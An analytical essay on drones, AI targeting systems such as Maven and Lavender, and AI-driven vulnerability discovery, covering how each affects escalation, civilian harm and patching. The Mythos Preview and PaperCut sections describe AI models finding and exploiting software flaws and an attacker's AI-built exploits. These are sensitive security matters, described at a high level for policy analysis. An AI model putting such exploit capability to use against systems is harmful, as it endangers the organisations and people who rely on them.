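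In late May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia and attacked another near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Both were part of the network Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles. Ukrainian officials said the radars also watched Ukraine's military activity. American officials disputed that the sites supported the war and told Ukraine they were concerned about the attacks. Since 2020 Russia's published policy had allowed it to use nuclear weapons if an attack on critical sites threatened its ability to retaliate.

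Losing a radar can also make a false alarm more dangerous. In September 1983, Soviet commanders could have waited for radar to show that the satellite warning was false, but a country with a damaged radar may have to rely on satellites alone. Russia did not respond to the attacks with nuclear weapons, and Ukraine soon attempted a larger operation.

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched small drones from trucks parked deep inside Russia, in an operation it called Spiderweb. The SBU said it used 117 drones, according to Fakti.bg. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five targeted air bases, including one at Belaya in Siberia, and says the attack on another, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way. The main targets were Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 bombers, which Russia no longer manufactures. They can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them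 to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to destroy them.

The SBU claimed 41 aircraft. Independent counts are much lower:

- The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft and that drone footage showed up to 23.
- Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, which analyses public images of the war, told The Insider that Ukraine had definitely destroyed seven Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers. Up to eight more had damage, though some of these may not have been able to fly before the attack.
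- Radio Free Europe also confirmed at least 11 bombers, according to Ukrinform's *Operation Spiderweb*, although the report adds that one of them may only have been damaged.

Eleven bombers is therefore a reasonable estimate of the confirmed losses. That is about a quarter of the SBU's figure, which also included damaged aircraft and aircraft other than bombers.

Automation probably played a supporting role. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* reports that Ukraine released new footage and more details a few days later. The SBU said that operators controlled the drones remotely, and that some used AI to continue along planned routes after losing their signal. It did not say how many. On this account, people rather than AI had chosen the targets in advance.

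Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces greatly increased the risk, because nobody could know how that country would respond. Russia called the raid terrorism and admitted some damage, according to Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers*. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the next day. On the night of 5 June, Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine in what it called retaliation. But it had also launched more than 400 drones on the night before the raid, so the retaliation looked much like the attacks it was already making.

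Trinkunas and Lin conclude that new technologies have so far not contributed to nuclear escalation in Ukraine. The raid and the radar strikes support this conclusion, but the circumstances of both made escalation unusually unlikely. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to mistake either attack for the start of a nuclear war. Neither attack touched the missiles and submarines that form most of Russia's second-strike force. The same drones would be much more alarming if they came from the United States, or if they struck a country with only a few dozen launchers. In either case, the lack of a crew would do little to reassure the country attacked.

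### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and drones already fly constantly along their disputed border in Kashmir, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare*. On 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India used missiles and crewed aircraft to attack what it called militant camps in Pakistan. Pakistan shot down some of the jets.

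Large drone attacks began after this exchange. India sent Israeli-made Harops, which circle over an area and then dive into a target, against Pakistani air defences. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones across the border on the night of 8 May, possibly to test Indian defences. Drones do not seem to have offered a stable place to stop, because the crisis escalated further. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire later that day.

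Drones may still have given both governments time, because they could show their publics that they were responding without risking more pilots. But the Harops were also attacking the defences that would have to stop a heavier strike. A drone that weakens air defences makes the next step easier to take, even if nobody would start a war over the loss of the drone. The crisis had also begun with many deaths and a battle between crewed aircraft, whereas Lin-Greenberg's scenario involved the loss of one Predator.

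### Adding up the two effects

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg finds that drone incidents are more frequent and less likely to escalate. Alnajar's main complaint is that Lin-Greenberg never works out what this means for the total amount of violence. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the total could rise or fall.

| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Flights into disputed airspace | 10 | 40 |
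| Chance of a shootdown per flight | 20% | 50% |
| Expected shootdowns | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of a retaliatory strike per shootdown | 50% | 10% |
| Expected retaliatory strikes | 1 | 2 |

A shootdown is one-fifth as likely to lead to retaliation when the aircraft is a drone, but the expected number of retaliatory strikes doubles because there are ten times as many shootdowns. If governments flew 15 drone missions instead of 40, the expected number of strikes would fall to 0.75, and drones would make the dispute safer.

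Researchers have better evidence for the last of these probabilities than for the first. Wargames, surveys and several real incidents suggest that leaders retaliate less when they lose a drone. Nobody has measured how many extra missions governments fly because they have drones, and the officers' survey is only a rough guide. The evidence therefore supports the restraining effect within a single incident, provided that the owner can spare the drone and nobody on the ground has died, but it does not establish that a rivalry with many drones is safer overall. Lin-Greenberg warns of "moral hazard", meaning that leaders who think losing a drone matters little may keep creating new confrontations.

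## AI targeting and the pace of war

Drones reduce what a government risks when it attacks, and AI targeting systems let it find targets faster. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used a system called Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven.

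An opponent that expects to lose a thousand sites in a day might strike first, scatter its forces or let local commanders fire without waiting for orders. A targeting system could therefore make war more dangerous even if it identified every target correctly.

### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. More than 100,000 personnel now use Palantir's software, the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

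A strike planned with Maven goes roughly like this:

1. The system combines data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted communications. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label and compares it with other intelligence.
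4. The system ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. Officers in the chain of command approve the strike, and a unit carries it out.
6. Sensors record the damage, and the system can produce a new list.

Before Maven, gathering information was the slowest part of targeting. Staff moved each detection by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said they spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines exercises in which an army corps used Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell. The cell matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq War that had more than 2,000 staff. But the corps was firing at practice targets, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well 20 people would cope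 with an enemy trying to deceive them.

Large language models, which came later, let analysts query the data in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections, CSIS reports. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

### What happens to human review

When software can propose targets faster than people can check them, commanders can add reviewers, leave some targets waiting or spend less time on each one. The table compares these options using invented numbers. It assumes that each reviewer works eight hours a day and that 2% of the proposed targets are wrong. A careful review catches 90% of these mistakes and a hurried one catches 50%.

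| | Before AI | With AI, more reviewers | With AI, same reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed per day | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Minutes per target | 96 | 96 | 4.8 |
| Wrong targets proposed | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong targets approved | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |

A targeting system can be more accurate than people and still lead to more mistaken strikes. If the software erred half as often as the analysts it replaced, the ten hurried reviewers would still approve five wrong targets a day, fifty times as many as before.

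Hurried reviewers may also trust the machine too much. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes automation bias, the human tendency to accept and follow a computer's recommendations. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, worries that human approval could become "a mere formality".

A correct detection can also lead to a bad decision. In 2019, during the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in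 it.

CSIS is more optimistic and thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. By Cukor's figures, if software did all the gathering, the same staff would have about 33 times as long for analysis, so they could handle 20 times as many targets and still spend longer thinking about each one. Whether review gets worse therefore depends on whether commanders spend the saved time on examining each target more carefully or on handling more targets. The army's stated goal was 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. For a cell of 20 people who did nothing else, that would be one decision per person every 72 seconds.

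### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel used two AI systems to propose targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Gospel mainly recommended buildings, and Lavender flagged people as likely militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that AI had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, while analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

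The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an investigation published by +972 Magazine in April 2024. They told him that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The officers said that early in the war, a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male.

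At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the reviews would take more than 18 years of full-time work. The army could not have used a list of that size quickly without a very large staff or very short reviews.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. This is hard to reconcile with the officers' accounts, though a cursory check might satisfy a formal requirement for review. The officers were anonymous, but their accounts are specific and mostly consistent.

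### What Maven did in Iran

The White House said in April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the campaign, an average of about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

The daily average is probably better evidence of Maven's speed than the first day's total, because planners could have prepared the opening list in advance. The Jerusalem Post, citing American press reports, says that Anthropic's language model Claude suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates while the military planned the attack. After the war began, the military needed new targets as it destroyed the old ones. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the combined system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

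Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to RTÉ. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. It refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic is challenging that designation in court. The restriction on autonomous weapons would not have stopped the military from using Claude to suggest targets for people to approve.

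### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. A preliminary assessment by Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school.

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review, which blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes'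 *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

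If these reports are right, Minab was a failure of the whole targeting process, although the software may have processed the bad data as designed. The deaths are a serious reason to object to hurried review, but they are poor evidence of a strategic effect, because the missiles caused them directly. Evidence of such an effect has to come from strikes that hit what their planners meant to hit.

### What the pace achieved

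For most of the Iran campaign, the technology seems to have worked as designed. According to former officials in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Cooper said the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days.

By mid-June the two sides had a preliminary peace deal, but in July they exchanged strikes for nearly two weeks around the Strait of Hormuz and as far away as Jordan. Cooper then recommended a halt because American forces had hit most of the targets chosen for that campaign, according to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026). In late November Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers using the strait.

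Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This confusion is older than AI, and *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) traces it through several American wars. Precision weapons made up 8% of American munitions in the 1991 Gulf War and 68% in Iraq in 2003, but the precision strikes on senior Iraqi leaders that year failed to kill them. Years of systematic targeting in Afghanistan did not stop the Taliban from retaking the country. Faster targeting can destroy more of an enemy's assets, but it cannot make the enemy agree to terms.

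A government that expects a quick victory may be more willing to start a war. The political scientist Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, considers this perhaps the greatest danger of any emerging technology. In her wargames, players routinely overestimated what a cyberweapon could do, which made them more likely to attack nuclear arsenals first. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, a month before the attack on Iran. The timing suggests a link, but Washington had many other reasons for the war. Even if Maven made American leaders overconfident, it would have changed its owner's behaviour and not a rival's.

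### How an opponent might adapt

Fast targeting may make waiting more dangerous for the other side, as the new weapon did in the earlier two-state game. Missile launchers that used to survive for a week might now last a day, so the state that owns them has a reason to fire them sooner. It could also spread them out, build decoys or authorise local commanders to retaliate if headquarters stops answering, much as the Soviet Union built its Perimeter system in case it lost its leaders.

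Opponents have adapted to automated targeting before. During the Vietnam War, the United States placed sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to find North Vietnamese supply routes. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde write that the system was at best mildly successful and that the North Vietnamese easily fooled it.

The evidence from Iran is harder to interpret. *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV, claims that American strikes in July hit decoys, empty crates and abandoned boats. Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, and the report presents the decoys as a sign that the Americans had run out of real targets. Armies also used decoys long before AI. The reports by Klare and CSIS focus on what Maven did for American forces and do not attribute any Iranian decision to it.

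Iran also had other reasons to adapt. The United States and Israel had already attacked it in June 2025, and losing its leader on the first day of the war would have given any government reason to worry about its chain of command. Attributing dispersal or delegated retaliation to AI would require more specific evidence, such as an Iranian order that refers to the speed of American targeting, or a change in Iranian plans soon after Maven's abilities became known.

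In November, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that rapid technological change increases the risks of escalation and miscalculation. His statement shows that Iran finds the argument useful, but not that Iranian commanders acted on it.

Some American sources suggest that speed had the opposite effect. According to Hvylya, one told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations" and reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Both effects are possible, because fast strikes can destroy launchers before they fire and also persuade the owner to fire the remaining ones sooner. In July the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly warned that American forces were short of interceptors, so Iran had kept some ability to retaliate.

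### Less time for diplomacy, or more

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) argues that relying too heavily on AI could lead to unintended fighting and unpredictable escalation, leaving less room for diplomacy. In 1914 mobilisation took days or weeks, and even that left little time for negotiation. A campaign that hits a thousand targets in its first day gives mediators far less time to arrange a pause before the damage is done.

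Faster preparation can also leave more time for diplomacy. If a government used to need three weeks to prepare an attack and can now do it in a day, it can negotiate for 20 more days before it has to start preparing. But its opponent then has 20 fewer days to notice the preparations and offer a concession. In practice the change is probably smaller, because governments keep war plans ready and ships still take weeks to arrive.

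Faster analysis can help defenders by exposing false alarms and by warning them of real threats sooner. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that AI cut the time to send threat warnings to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That gives a pilot more time to escape. A president deciding whether to retaliate would benefit only by using the extra minutes to check the warning, and an opponent with equally fast weapons could eliminate that extra time.

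The July pause is some evidence against the claim that a fast war leaves too little time for diplomacy. President Trump stopped the strikes while Omani officials were negotiating in Tehran, and he was influenced by Cooper's advice that few useful targets remained. The fast pace of the strikes may even have helped by using up the target list sooner. But Ynet does not mention AI, and the shortage of interceptors was also a reason to stop. The pause came five months into a war between very unequal opponents. Lost time is most worrying in the first hours of a crisis between nuclear powers, which the Iran war did not test.

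Erskine and Miller expect AI to start advising leaders on the earlier decision of whether to go to war. Automation bias would matter more in that decision than in choosing targets, because accepting a single recommendation could start a war.

### Whether better targeting makes war safer

Supporters of AI targeting also argue that it can spare civilians. Mishra and colleagues describe systems that can pause an attack when they detect passers-by or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. Schneider adds that machines do not feel fear, anger or fatigue, which can lead soldiers to break the laws of war.

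Shabibi, writing for the monitoring group Airwars, examined American operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. He found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm, which increased afterward. This counts against the assumption that better detection automatically protects civilians, but it does not prove that Maven caused the increase, since a campaign's pace and rules can change at the same time as its software. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get protective features in AI tools because they rarely ask for them.

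A targeting system that can reliably find launchers, headquarters and senior commanders gives an opponent more reason to act early, even if the system spares every civilian. Similarly, the Pershing II missile frightened Soviet leaders partly because it was accurate enough to hit their command bunkers.

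## AI that finds software flaws

Iran had faced a much more selective weapon long before the 2026 war. In 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It changed their speed until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It worked as designed inside the plant, but it also spread far beyond Natanz, and security researchers identified it in 2010.

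Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and by late 2013 had installed about 19,000, roughly twice as many as in 2010. Hackers linked to Iran began disrupting the websites of American banks in late 2011, and in August 2012 they erased data on tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. In a leaked 2013 memo, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activity against Iran's nuclear programme, and thought Iran had also learned from a destructive cyberattack on its own oil industry. The analysts were not writing for the public, so the memo is fairly good evidence that Iran was retaliating. It is weaker evidence that Iran was retaliating for Stuxnet in particular, because Iran had started to build up its cyber forces before anyone identified the worm.

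Stuxnet depended on several secret flaws in ordinary software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something its owner does not want, such as reveal data. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is an update that fixes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developer does not know about, so no patch exists. Finding zero-days used to take experts a long time, but AI can now find them in large numbers.

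### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that within weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest vulnerability was 27 years old. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

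Mythos Preview could also write exploits. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Firefox's developers had already fixed those flaws in a newer version, so the test measured how well a model can exploit known flaws. The ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from training specifically for this work, so other developers should expect it to appear in their models too.

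Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched at the time. Anthropic's reviewers checked serious reports by hand before sending them on, partly to avoid giving developers more work than they could handle.

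The decision depended on predicting what other people would do. Carlini and colleagues expected that attackers might benefit first if AI companies released such models carelessly, and that the transition could be "tumultuous" even if they were careful. Some of this is ordinary concern about misuse, but Anthropic also considered how quickly defenders, who would be doing nothing wrong, could respond to a sudden increase in known flaws. Glasswing is therefore a rare example of a release decision that took strategic effects into account.

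The restriction also had limits. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Glasswing also seemed to leave out the main makers of control equipment for power grids and water plants. IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, which would put them at Mythos's level by November 2026 or sooner. The programme could therefore give defenders a head start of months, but probably not years.

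Announcing the model also changed behaviour before most organisations could use it. Alspach (2026) reports in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that many businesses mobilised immediately, and that senior leaders paid attention and even panicked. At first, about 80% of the consulting firm Accenture's conversations with worried clients were about patching faster. Six months later, about 80% were about rethinking how clients managed security. These are one executive's rough estimates, but they suggest that companies responded to the large number of flaws they expected as well as to those they already knew about.

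### From a fix to an attack

A published patch helps attackers as well as defenders. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and work out where the flaw was. Anyone who has not installed the patch is in more danger than before it was published. This problem is older than AI, but AI makes the comparison faster and cheaper.

Attackers may not even need to see a patch to exploit a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a software developer whose AI agents found an exploit when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. This is one person's experience, but it is a problem for open-source projects, whose developers often share news of a flaw privately while they prepare a fix. A leaked hint could now be enough for an attacker to find an exploit.

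The most dramatic figures on speed come from Zero Day Clock, a website that collects public records of vulnerabilities and attacks. According to IAPS, these records show that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Most of the drop came before Mythos Preview existed, and IAPS says only that AI is "likely" contributing.

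The latest figure may also exaggerate the change. Suppose attackers exploit half of a group of flaws after one day and the other half after two years, so the true average is about a year. Someone who measures the group four months after disclosure will see only the first half and get an average of one day. If the 2026 figure covers flaws disclosed in 2026, it has the same problem, because any slow attacks on them haven't happened yet. The trend towards faster attacks is probably real, but 20 hours is not a reliable estimate of how long a typical defender has.

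Google's data are more informative about what attackers are doing. The company counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026). At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 212, an increase of two thirds. Google attributed the rise to attackers rapidly exploiting dangerous flaws, not to a flood of new zero-days. Its researchers thought attackers might be using AI to analyse patches because this was easier than finding new flaws. They had stronger evidence by November, when a Google report described attackers using language models to reverse-engineer patches (cited in Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026).

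An attack on PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing, shows how quickly AI can act once an exploit works. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reports that on 31 August 2026 an attacker used AI to develop exploits and then compromised 440 installations in 48 countries. The attacker breached eleven organisations within 26 seconds. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, puts the total number of victims at 395 organisations.

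PaperCut's developer had released an emergency patch by 28 August, so the victims had about three days to install it. That fits the pattern of attacks following a fix. But *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaw when the patch came out, so it may not have helped the victims much. The campaign was also plain misuse, since the attacker did the damage directly. It matters here mainly because it gives other organisations a good reason to install patches immediately.

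### More patches and less testing

The number of flaws that need fixing has also grown. Most disclosed vulnerabilities receive a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security body FIRST had expected fewer, even after raising its forecast for the whole year to about 66,000 in June.

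A researcher at VulnCheck attributed most of the surge in catalogue entries to AI. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with just 442 entries, or about 0.5%, though a company that used Mythos on its own software might not have mentioned Anthropic. Another factor, according to Zero Day Clock, is that more organisations can now add entries to the catalogue, which would raise the count even if nobody found flaws any faster. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that FIRST's researchers saw no general decline in software quality behind the increase.

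Microsoft's monthly release on 14 July fixed a record number of flaws. *Microsoft just released its biggest Patch Tuesday ever* (Fadilpašić, 2026) counts 622, while *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) counts at least 570. Krebs's count is almost three times the previous record, set a month earlier. Nearly 60 of the flaws were critical, and attackers were already exploiting three. Microsoft attributed the increase to flaws found with the help of AI.

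These totals are a poor measure of danger because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, as Wilson (2026) points out in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*. VulnCheck found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of disclosed vulnerabilities. But the total has doubled, so applying that share to CVE.ICU's figures would give about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and almost 1,400 in 2026 so far. The true increase is uncertain because more organisations can now file entries.

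Organisations usually test a patch before installing it everywhere, because it can break programs that depend on the old version. The table below uses invented numbers to show how faster attacks affect the decision to test first. Testing takes ten days and reduces the chance that a patch causes an outage from 5% to 1%. An outage costs 20 and a breach costs 100.

| | Slow attackers | Fast attackers |
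|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach per day without the patch | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Expected cost of waiting ten days | 0.5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of skipping the tests | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Better choice | Test first | Patch immediately |
| Patches per year | 100 | 200 |
| Expected outages per year | 1 | 10 |

Skipping the tests is the right decision for a company that faces fast attackers, but it makes each patch five times as likely to cause an outage. The number of patches also doubles, so the company has ten times as many outages. A company with enough money can hire more staff to test and install patches faster. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws Mythos had found.

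Many organisations cannot patch flaws quickly. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, cited by IAPS, only 15% installed patches at least once a month. Nearly half named staff shortages as a major obstacle, and a similar share named the risk of downtime. A water company that cannot stop its pumps for an update may leave a known flaw in place for years.

### The outages of October and November 2026

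In October researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites around the world. AI had helped to find them. *PHP Vulnerability Fallout After European Government Websites Go Offline* (Cerrudo, 2026) describes how some European governments suspended their own online services. *Critical PHP Flaws Spur Global Patch Effort, Temporary Shutdowns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a worldwide rush to install the fixes. The governments' precaution interrupted their services whether or not an attacker would have reached them.

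Larger failures followed in November. Some commentators blamed all of them on hasty security patches, but the evidence supports this for only one.

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause | Link to a security patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer | Unknown |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Network update and a flood of data | None reported |
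| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting its hardware systems | None reported |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | None reported |
| 17 November | NSA | Patches for the PHP flaws | Stated by the intelligence director |

Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but did not explain what the original fix was for. The FAA's failure led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. CBS News's *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* cites sources who said a network update had caused a system crash. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the agency blamed a flood of data from two sites. Both explanations could be true, since a faulty update can produce such a flood, but neither involves a security patch.

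The NSA's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days, according to Matishak (2026) in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, though his sources said that intelligence work on the Middle East did not suffer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted as expected after staff installed PHP patches. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who gave the same explanation.

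If Clayton is right, the NSA outage meets all three conditions of the earlier test: AI found real flaws as its users intended, the agency changed its systems because of them, and that change caused the damage. The harm was small, and the agency was responding to a general danger from hackers rather than to a particular rival. But the chain of causes is better documented than in most of the military cases.

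The US government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them. A separate breach of an unclassified CIA system did involve an attacker. Grantham-Philips and colleagues found that the outages still led to conspiracy theories online. In a military crisis, officials might also wonder whether failures at an airport regulator, a major bank and an intelligence agency within five days were the start of an attack. More frequent accidents would then cause more false alarms. This danger is still hypothetical. Officials had days to investigate in November, but leaders in a crisis might have to decide sooner.

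### Using or keeping secret flaws

Intelligence agencies keep some zero-days secret so they can use them for spying or sabotage. A flaw loses most of its value once the software's developer finds and fixes it. The online essay *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, by a self-described non-expert, suggests that governments might use their zero-days soon if they expect Mythos to expose them. This resembles Fearon's account of preventive war, in which a state acts because its position will be weaker later.

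A simple model shows when the argument works. Suppose a secret flaw is worth 10 to a government if it uses the flaw today and 30 if it saves it for a major crisis. Each month there is a 2% chance that the crisis arrives, and a chance *r* that somebody else finds and fixes the flaw. The chance that the crisis comes first is about 2/(2 + *r*), with *r* in percent, so keeping the flaw is worth

30 × 2/(2 + *r*)

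In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile each year, or roughly 0.5% a month. At that rate, keeping the flaw is worth 24, so the government should wait. It should use the flaw immediately only if *r* rises above 4%, eight times the estimated monthly rate. The total number of disclosed vulnerabilities has only about doubled since 2025. But Glasswing concentrated on widely used software, where intelligence agencies also look for flaws, so discovery there may have sped up more.

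Governments might not hurry, for two reasons. As the essay acknowledges, AI may miss the kinds of flaws that skilled people found and kept secret. A government may also care less about losing a flaw if it expects its own AI to find a replacement. That government would have no deadline, but it would also have less reason to save its flaws for an emergency, so it might use them in minor disputes that would not have justified the loss before.

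IAPS expects individual zero-days to lose some of their value as more people discover them. Instead of stockpiling them, states with enough computing power might search a particular target's software for flaws when they need them. If so, a large stockpile would matter less and access to advanced AI chips would matter more.

Nobody has measured any of these effects. If governments had rushed to use their stockpiles after April, Google might have seen a surge in zero-day attacks, but it found that faster exploitation of high-risk flaws was driving the increase. This is only weak evidence against a rush, because governments try to hide such operations and victims may discover them only years later.

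### How governments responded

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in May to prepare for a wave of patches. At a US congressional committee hearing in June, a Google executive warned of a "deluge" of vulnerabilities. Some officials worried that the warnings could be harmful. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then an official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, said names such as "vulnpocalypse" made the problem sound unsolvable, according to Hendrix and Faler.

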